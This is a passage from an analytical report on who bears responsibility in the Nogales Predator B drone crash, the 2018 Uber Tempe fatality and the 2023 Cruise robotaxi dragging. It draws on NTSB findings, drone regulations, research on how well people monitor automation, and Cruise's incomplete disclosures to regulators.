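The NTSB identified the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor whose presence the agency had required. The contributing factors it listed were the repeated console lock-ups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures, and the agency's inadequate surveillance of the programme. When only preliminary findings were available, FlightGlobal had reported that "operator error" caused the crash.

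Some of the blame belongs to the pilot. The checklist was at the console. The technician should have taken the second seat and helped him go through it, but the pilot made the switch alone. He probably had no need to hurry, because the autopilot was holding the aircraft's height and heading when the screen froze. After the link was lost, he also failed to give the controllers the details the flight's authorisation required, such as the route and the remaining fuel.

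His training explains much of this. He had 3,571 hours of flying experience, but only 27 of them on the Predator B. Most of his uncrewed flying had been on the smaller Predator A, whose console has no condition lever to match. He had missed five parts of the Predator B course, including handovers on the ground and in the air, and his records show no specific training in switching consoles. On 5 May, ten days after the crash, the Air Force officer who vetted the contractor's pilots refused to approve him because of the missing training.

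The pilot was flying because General Atomics had asked the border agency to accept him before the Air Force had decided. According to the agency, one of its staff, who was still training for the vetting job, agreed verbally on condition that an instructor was physically in the control station. The condition was sensible, since the instructor spotted the misplaced lever as soon as he saw it, but nothing prevented the flight from going ahead without him there.

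The agency had known about the lock-ups for months. Logs in the station recorded nine in the three months before the crash, including two on the day of take-off. Staff usually dealt with them by turning the power off and on again, and nobody found the cause. The NTSB warned in its letter to the agency that swapping the processor cards may have moved the fault to the backup console. The officials who supervised General Atomics' maintenance work had no expertise in engineering or maintenance. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft operated by the Coast Guard had also stopped after its crew switched consoles, but that crew restarted it.

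No outside body was in a position to catch these failings. Flights by government agencies were exempt from the FAA's rules on crew training, aircraft certification and maintenance, so the border agency was, in the NTSB's words, "solely responsible" for overseeing the safety of its own flights. The FAA had also waived a requirement for the border agency to certify that the aircraft was airworthy, because the agency could not do so. The programme had begun in August 2005 and was flying missions by October.

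### What the investigators recommended

Of the 22 recommendations, 17 went to the border agency and five to the FAA. Only two of the agency's 17 were about training pilots. Others asked it to:

- make accidental engine shutdowns impossible and rank the warnings by urgency
- find out why the consoles froze, and put aviation engineers in charge of overseeing maintenance
- keep a backup pilot, or somebody equally capable, readily available
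- plan lost-link routes that end in a safe place to crash
- record all conversations between the pilot and those supporting the flight, including telephone calls.

The NTSB addressed none of its recommendations to General Atomics. Instead, it asked the agency to require the manufacturer to make the changes. This was appropriate because an operator decides what equipment it will accept. General Atomics had proposed software that would block a transfer if the levers' positions did not match, but when the NTSB wrote its letter, 18 months after the crash, it still did not have the design details it needed to judge the fix. Meanwhile, in November 2006, a console had locked up during a flight of another of the agency's Predator Bs. The pilot brought the aircraft back, but a camera fault altered his view during the landing and he steered it off the runway.

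The main evidence on whether the agency acted comes from a 2012 survey by Concannon and Worrells, in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*. They received 39 usable replies from pilots and camera operators, out of a workforce of fewer than 100. Thirty-four agreed that their aircraft had measures to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, and 28 thought that their organisation had done enough about lock-ups. Only four agreed that their organisation recorded telephone calls, and 22 disagreed that the control station's layout reflected modern knowledge of how people use equipment. Concannon worked for General Atomics, and the respondents were judging their own employers, so the unfavourable answers are more convincing than the favourable ones.

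### Who answers for a civil drone flight

Civil drone rules mostly do not cover government flights like this one, but they contain three ways of dividing the duties that went unmet at Nogales.

Part 107, the 2016 US rule for small commercial drones, puts one person in charge, the "remote pilot in command". This person holds an FAA certificate, checks that the drone is in a safe condition before each flight, and is directly responsible for the flight. The pilot, or an observer working with the pilot, must normally keep the drone in sight, and nobody may fly more than one drone at a time without a waiver. This arrangement suits a photographer with a single drone, who controls most of what might go wrong.

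EU Regulation 2019/947 gives the operator and the remote pilot separate duties, so an operator cannot meet its own by hiring a good pilot. One person can be both. In the "specific" category, which covers medium-risk flights, the operator must write the procedures, maintain the equipment, make sure that its pilots are competent and assign one to each flight. The pilot must be fit to fly, check that the system is safe, follow the operator's procedures and break off a flight that endangers others. If a drone flies with no possibility of intervention, the operator must assign the pilot's tasks to somebody.

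In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, such as parcel deliveries and pipeline inspections. It would make the company the main responsible party and require it to appoint an operations supervisor. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA's description of the supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" safe and secure operation. Part 107 describes the remote pilot in almost the same words, so the FAA has largely moved the pilot's job description to a manager. Among other duties, the supervisor would have to make sure that staff training is adequate, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025).

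According to AirData's *Part 108*, a flight coordinator could watch several drones in the air at once and would intervene when necessary. AirData treats the role as compulsory, but SkyTrade, a trade site, reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only where the manufacturer's operating instructions do. If SkyTrade is right, some flights could have nobody assigned to intervene.

| | Part 107 (US, in force) | Regulation 2019/947 (EU, in force) | Part 108 (US, proposed) |
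|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for the flight | Remote pilot in command | Operator and remote pilot, each for their own duties | Company, through its operations supervisor |
| Proof of competence | FAA certificate | Training that the authorisation specifies | Company training, experience or expertise |
| Watches the drone | Pilot, one drone at a time | Remote pilot | Flight coordinator, possibly several drones |
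| Keeps it fit to fly | Pilot checks before each flight | Operator maintains, pilot checks | Company |

Part 108 is not yet final. The FAA sent its final version to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews new regulations, on 10 July 2026, but the contents were not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Congress has set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for issuing the rule (AVweb, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The August 2025 proposal is therefore the latest public text, and it may be close to the final rule. Pete Meachum, the transport department's chief of staff, said that what is already public "is very much what's coming" (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

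### Pilots' objections and the industry's reply

Pilots' groups worried about uncrewed aircraft long before Part 108. After the Nogales crash, AOPA, which represents private pilots in the US, wanted the FAA to certify uncrewed aircraft to the same level of safety as piloted ones. Part 108 instead relies heavily on companies to train and supervise their own staff.

More than half of the comments on the proposal concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to yield to Part 108 drones, except when taking off or landing at airports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) reports that many commenters said rules that change from place to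 place would confuse pilots, and that some raised practical concerns about crewed aircraft yielding at all.

A pilot flying low in an old aeroplane with no transmitter would have a legal duty to avoid a drone that she may be unable to see until it is too late. Although she would have the authority and the means to turn, she might not know in time that she needed to.

One option raised in the consultation is to give her a portable transmitter, which would make the drone responsible for avoiding her. This would close the gap if the transmitters are cheap and reliable and the drones detect them. The FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026 to ask about these conditions. A report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft was incomplete.

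The drone companies mostly argue that they need settled rules. Keller Cliffton, who runs the delivery company Zipline, said at the event FedScoop covered that investors will stay away if they cannot tell what the regulations will be. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* adds that a general rule would free qualified operators from applying for a separate waiver for each kind of operation. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, also made a safety argument. In FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, he compared current conditions to the Wild West and said that a common standard, with the FAA checking compliance, would be much better. His argument partly answers AOPA's old complaint about missing standards, but neither he nor Cliffton explains how a pilot should avoid a drone she cannot see.

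### Would a responsible company have kept the Predator flying?

None of the three rules would have covered the Nogales flight. A government agency was operating it, and the Predator B could weigh 10,000 pounds and flew at 15,000 feet. Part 107 covers drones of up to 55 pounds, and Part 108 is meant for low-altitude flights. We can still ask what would have happened if the agency had followed the same division of duties.

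Part 107's approach would have changed little. The accident pilot already held a commercial licence and an instructor's certificate, which are far harder to get than the certificate for small drones, but he lacked practice on this console. Making him solely responsible would also have focused attention on his missed checklist and hidden the nine console lock-ups.

The European division of duties would have helped more, because it requires the operator to make sure the pilot is competent for the operation and to keep the equipment in good order. The agency had failed to do either before the pilot sat down at the controls.

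Part 108's operations supervisor resembles a duty holder in British defence, and would have been better placed than the pilot to prevent the crash. A supervisor at Sierra Vista could have seen during the afternoon that the consoles had frozen twice and that a half-trained pilot was on the rota. The delay before take-off alone would have given the supervisor nearly two hours to act, while the pilot had two minutes. A supervisor with the power to cancel flights could have grounded the aircraft or refused to let the pilot take over without his instructor in the room.

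But the border agency was already responsible for the safety of its flights, and that did not prevent the crash. It lacked engineers who could judge the contractor's work, and left the decision about the pilot to a trainee. A company under Part 108 could likewise appoint a supervisor who lacks the necessary knowledge, especially since the role, according to Drone U's *New FAA Regulations*, requires no specific FAA certificate. The flight coordinators could be worse off than the Nogales pilot if a screen freezes while they are watching several drones.

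The proposal's other requirements therefore matter at least as much as the supervisor. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) notes that companies would have to keep detailed records and make sure that staff are qualified and fit for duty. Those running the riskier operations would also need a safety management system, a process for finding hazards, fixing them and checking that the fixes work. Such a system should catch a pattern like nine unexplained lock-ups, provided somebody outside the company inspects the system.

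The NTSB recommended that the FAA require every operator of uncrewed aircraft to report, within 30 days, malfunctions that affect safety, and that the FAA evaluate the reports. Such a rule might have done more to protect this flight than any change in who was responsible. If it had existed in July 2004, the FAA would have received a report of the Coast Guard's engine shutdown more than a year before the border agency's first mission, in time to ask for a console that blocked the transfer.

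## The Uber test car in Tempe in 2018: one operator convicted, no company charged

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety operator in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She sat in the driver's seat, with a steering wheel and brake pedal in front of her, while Uber's experimental software drove the modified Volvo XC90. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. Companies that remove the driver often have somebody monitor the vehicle remotely, and the crash shows how that person can be blamed when the monitoring fails.

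Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. Vasquez, the operator, was streaming a television show on her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber never faced a criminal charge, although federal investigators found that the company had removed or neglected several other safeguards.

### The last six seconds

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data and on video of the operator.

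| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar makes the first detection |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates too | |
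| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Too late to steer around her; a one-second braking delay begins |
| About 1 | | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Delay ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |
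| 0 | | | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. As she walked steadily across the road, it therefore registered a series of objects that were either motionless or travelling in the next lane.

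Uber had built in the braking delay to avoid false alarms. Its software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit allowed. It then delayed braking for one second, without sounding an alarm, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. If not, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to soften the impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, assuming the brakes reached that force at once.

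The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its factory system prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the upper limit for Volvo's pedestrian detection. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash at the same speed with a standard XC90 and a dummy, the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

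### What Vasquez could have done

Vasquez had looked down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and had done so 23 times in the last three minutes. On her first lap of the route she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but its records show that she had not.

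The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. Nothing blocked the view, and five of the six nearby streetlights were working. A police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had disengaged and alerted Vasquez, who took the wheel three seconds later. The final alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact, so only somebody already watching the road could have prevented the collision.

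### What Uber and Arizona left to the operator

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made logging simpler, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat so that it could run more cars. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second operator might have spotted a hazard or told Vasquez to put her phone down. Combining the jobs also gave the remaining operator a legitimate reason to look away from the road.

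A camera in each car recorded the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no evidence that anybody had reviewed her recordings.

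Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager but had no experience in safety management. As a result, the company relied on its operators to deal with a hazard it knew about, pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to look out for such pedestrians, and operators routinely met them on the road. Yet its software made no allowance for pedestrians who intended to cross this way.

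Arizona relied on them too. An executive order of 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that, among other things, the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. Companies with a person in the car had to meet only the rules for ordinary vehicles, so Uber, which had an operator in its car, submitted nothing. California required a permit and training for operators. The federal government asked developers for safety reports but did not require or evaluate them. When the NTSB completed its investigation, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held California testing permits.

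### The prosecutions

The prosecutor's office for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so neighbouring Yavapai County took over the decision on charges. Sheila Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote in a letter of 4 March that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, and her office offered no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

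Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, according to the broadcaster KTNV, and under the plea agreement her conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

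| | What the NTSB found | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Failed to watch the road and the system, the probable cause of the crash | Guilty plea, three years' probation |
| Uber | Assessed risks poorly, oversaw its operators badly and did too little about complacency, all of which contributed | No charge |
| Arizona's transport department | Oversaw testing insufficiently, which contributed | No charge |

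The investigators also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there as a contributing factor and thought that methamphetamine had possibly impaired her judgement.

The NTSB does not assign fault, and a badly run safety programme is not necessarily a crime, so Polk may have had good reasons not to charge Uber. But she made that decision eight months before the board adopted its report. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against the company's.

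### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can protect a technology by absorbing the blame when a system they had little control over fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Accounts that cover only the pilots' mistakes leave out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

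Critics of the case against Vasquez made a similar complaint. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported their fear that justice would not be done if she alone were held responsible, and not her employer, the carmaker or the road's designers.

Vasquez took all the criminal blame, as we would expect from Elish's account. It is harder to argue that she had little control. She could have disengaged the software at once by braking, steering or pressing down a red knob. She had completed at least three weeks of training and covered the route 73 times with the software driving. Investigators found no sign that she was tired, drunk or drugged. She also knew that Uber prohibited phones. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, the text of a WIRED feature about her, describes a poster in Uber's garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the words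 "It Can Wait".

By the four-part test, Vasquez had the authority and the means to stop the car throughout, and would have had the information and the time if she had been watching. She lost both through an earlier choice, as a drunk driver loses the ability to react. An operator who misses a hazard after trying to watch for 40 dull minutes has a good excuse, but Vasquez was looking elsewhere for about a third of the trip.

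*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably expect Vasquez to respond instantly. It classifies the car as Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023) explain in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* that a Level 3 driver may look away until the car signals them to take over, whereas a Level 2 driver has to keep watching. If Vasquez had been a Level 3 driver, she could fairly have complained that the car alerted her too late. But Uber's procedures required her to watch continuously, with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Her job resembled a Level 2 driver's, in a car whose software did almost all the driving.

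For months before the crash, Uber also had the information, time, authority and means to prevent it. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the brakes so that the factory emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

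The term "moral crumple zone" is therefore a better description of how prosecutors and courts distributed punishment than of Vasquez's conduct. She deserved blame, and the main objection to her prosecution is that no one else was charged.

### Why people are bad at watching machines

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge points out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. That person gets less practice at the task, yet has to step in just when the situation is unusual. Bainbridge adds that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour.

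The half-hour figure comes from experiments that Norman Mackworth began in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force found that radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 per cent of them in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

Reliable automation can make people worse at monitoring it. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do simulated flight tasks by hand while an automated system managed the engine. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. They noticed nearly all of the failures when monitoring the automation was their only task. This is evidence against giving a safety operator a second job on a tablet.

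Later driving studies are less encouraging about people who have only one job. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people to do nothing but watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly.

Victor and colleagues (2018) put 76 people in cars on a test track. After about 30 minutes of nearly faultless automated driving, each person came upon a stationary car or a large bag of rubbish that the automated car would not avoid. Twenty-one hit the obstacle while looking at it, and some explained that they had expected the car to respond. An attentive operator in Tempe might likewise have seen Herzberg and waited for the car to brake. The two to four seconds in the crash report is therefore the time available to an operator who did not expect the car to respond.

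People's habits also change as they come to trust a system. In a field trial by Reagan and colleagues (2021), 20 volunteers drove cars with driver assistance for a month. By the end, drivers whose system both steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that drivers of a partly automated Tesla learned to respond promptly to the car's attention reminders, but did not necessarily pay more attention between them.

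Most of these experiments measured lapses in people who were trying to do the job, and none shows that Vasquez could not help watching television. The NTSB described her distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Visual Expert, a private website, argues that the board contradicted its own analysis of how poorly people supervise automation when it concluded that she caused the crash. But the two findings are compatible. Complacency makes it likely that some operators will pick up a phone, and a company should plan for that, but it does not excuse the operators who do.

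### When the safeguard is a person

An organisation that relies on a human monitor needs to know how often the monitor fails, as it would for a brake or a sensor. On the figures for this trip, a hazard appearing at a random moment had roughly a one in three chance of finding Vasquez looking down. Suppose that an independent automatic brake fails to prevent a collision in 3 cases out of 20, as in Volvo's simulation. The chance that neither would work is then:

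0.34 × 0.15 ≈ 0.05, or about 1 in 20

These numbers are rough because simulated variations are not real-world probabilities, and people can miss something even while looking at it. But the second safeguard makes a large difference, and Uber had turned it off without regularly checking how well the first one worked.

An earlier alarm would also help a monitor. Uber's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg for more than four seconds, and nothing in the car alerted Vasquez. A warning at every change would have produced so many false alarms that operators would have learned to ignore them. But a company that leaves out these warnings has to provide another safeguard for the hazards its operators miss.

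Uber's new camera could detect where an operator was looking, but not whether she understood that the car was about to hit somebody. The company also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. Two hours is four times Bainbridge's half-hour, so it would make sense for the two trained people in the car to swap seats more often.

Someone with the power to stop testing must also be accountable for the monitors' performance. Before the crash, that person at Uber was the head of operations, who was also responsible for keeping the cars on the road. After the crash, the company created a separate safety department, moved operator training into it, and let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

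## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023: a harmful fallback and an incomplete account

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. It had no passengers and, unlike the Uber car in Tempe, no safety operator. Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), was running the taxi under a California permit for driverless cars. Contractors in Arizona could connect to a car that needed help.

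The main evidence is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed it with a state regulator, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. GM was also the firm's client, and Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that GM's internal discussions are missing from the report. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommends assuming that both the report and Exponent's analysis present Cruise as favourably as possible, so their admissions of fault are more reliable than their defences of the company.

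### From the first impact to the final stop

The woman had started to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The timeline combines Exponent's figures with Koopman's reconstruction, and its zero point is the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | She pauses, with oncoming traffic blocking her way |
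| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect |
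| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with her still underneath |

A human driver would probably have hit her as well. Exponent estimates that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking to a halt would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but the Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

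Software can react faster than that. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had ordered braking when she landed in its lane, about half a second earlier than it did. That calculation is hard to reconcile with Exponent's summary, which suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, two seconds before she landed.

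Koopman also criticises what the robotaxi did before the Nissan hit the woman. While she was crossing the robotaxi's lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The robotaxi's behaviour after the impact compares much less favourably with a human driver's. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed hitting something and not driven on without checking.

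### Why the fallback did harm

After a collision, the robotaxi's software had to choose between an emergency stop and a gentler response called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to get out of the traffic. Exponent's account of the choice, part of which Cruise redacted, runs roughly as follows:

1. The software detected that the car had hit something.
2. It asked whether the object was a vehicle. It treated everything else as a person, so its failure to keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian made no difference here.
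3. It worked out which side of the car had been hit from where it had last tracked the object. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could see only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software concluded that she was beside the car.
4. It rated a side impact as less serious than a frontal one, so it chose to pull over.
5. It checked whether the car was already in a suitable place. The car was in the outermost lane, but the software's map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the car moved off.

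The car dragged the woman because its software was wrong about both where she was and where the car was. If the software had got either right, the car would apparently have stayed where it was.

The robotaxi never detected that the woman was underneath it. Her body held the car back and one wheel spun. The mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered a different fallback, intended for a car with impaired driving ability. Without that fallback, the robotaxi could have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

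Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or a contributing software fault. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to take a damaged or confused car out of traffic, which is usually sensible. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded Cruise cars blocked streets may have influenced the design. The design depended on a car being able to move safely just after hitting a person, as the Predator's fallback at Nogales depended on a running engine.

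The term "minimal risk condition" encourages the mistake because, as Koopman points out, nobody has to show that the risk is minimal. The term also describes the car's final state, but the woman's additional injuries came from the car's attempt to reach that state.

Cruise cars with this software failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition because they could not be relied on to stay still if somebody were underneath. This was true of every car with the software, including those that had never hit anyone.

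### What the remote staff could see and do

The contractors in Arizona did not watch each car continuously. The robotaxi alerted them after the impact and sent a three-second video of the collision. They connected within five seconds. By then the car had been pulling over for about three seconds, and their video was slightly delayed.

Cruise interviewed members of the team eight and ten days later. According to the interviewer's notes, one operator had seen the woman flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", while another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts with the operators because one declined an interview and the other did not reply. As Fortune (2024) reported, the investigation never established exactly what the team saw.

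An operator had at most about four seconds to interpret delayed pictures and intervene. The software had sent no request for permission to move, and Cruise later told regulators that the car had moved without human input and that remote staff gave input only after it had stopped. Blaming the operators for the dragging would create a capability gap.

The contractors could do much more once the car had stopped. A bystander called the emergency services at 9:31 p.m., and at 9:37 firefighters and police spoke to the contractors through the car and told them to keep it still. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called the emergency services themselves, although the contractors knew that somebody was hurt and had the time, and presumably the means, to call.

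He argues that a safety operator in the car could have prevented the dragging. He is probably right, since even someone as distracted as Vasquez would have felt the impact.

### Who at Cruise knew, and when

The news took more than six hours to get from Arizona to Cruise's managers. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the night and the following day from messages and interviews:

| Time | What happened |
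|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:32 p.m. | Cruise receives a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 9:49 p.m. | It classes the crash as minor |
| By 10:30 p.m. | Support staff are at the scene, where a contractor photographs a trail of blood |
| 11:30 p.m. | Cruise reclassifies the crash as major and alerts up to 200 more employees |
| 3 October, 12:53 a.m. | It publishes a statement about the Nissan's role |
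| 2:14 a.m. | A full 45-second video is ready, but nobody receives a notification until 6:28 |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director deduces the dragging from the remote centre's data and posts it in a channel with 77 members |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses it |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it and decide not to correct the public statement |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers ask whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer decide against it |
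| Before 6:05 p.m. | Senior leaders disband the emergency team |

The contractor's photographs could have resolved the question that night, but someone told him to bring his phone to the office instead of posting them as usual. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. Nobody seems to have asked the remote operators either. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it because it involved too much manual work.

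Early press reports had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Correcting them was reasonable, but Cruise's leaders came to focus on almost nothing else. From the morning of 3 October until well into the afternoon, Cruise's press team told journalists that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. By then, senior members of the team knew that this was false.

### What Cruise told the regulators

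Cruise planned to play the full video to officials and answer whatever they asked. It met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, at 10:30 a.m. According to notes from the preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue". During the NHTSA meeting, the engineer's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. He also paused it after the first impact to take questions and, according to at least two people present, forgot to restart it. Nobody mentioned the dragging. A Cruise lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again.

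Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later it filed the written report that the agency requires within a day of a crash. This report must describe events before, during and after the collision, but a paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted it, and it described only the collision. The ten-day report also described only the collision. Cruise included the dragging in the 30-day report on 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account.

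California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met with Cruise employees at 11:30 a.m. on 3 October. Most of the employees recalled playing the full video, with interruptions. The DMV said the footage it saw ended at the first stop, and one Cruise employee agreed. An examination of the engineer's computer could not establish whether the full video had been played.

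Quinn Emanuel thinks it more likely that Cruise played or tried to play the full video, but calls the dispute "beside the point" because nobody told the DMV about the dragging. At most, someone mentioned that the car had gone to a minimal risk condition. Even an official who understood that term would not have learned from it that a woman was under the car.

Cruise also did not mention the dragging when it telephoned the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, on 3 October. Cruise's employee remembered offering to show the video, but the CPUC's analyst did not recall an offer. On 19 October Cruise sent the video with written answers that described the car pulling over but left out the dragging.

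Only the city's transport, police and fire officials learned of the car's second movement that day. At 3:30 p.m. the video played without trouble, and they watched it up to half a dozen times. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it was. The DMV later wrote that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency.

### Bad management or concealment?

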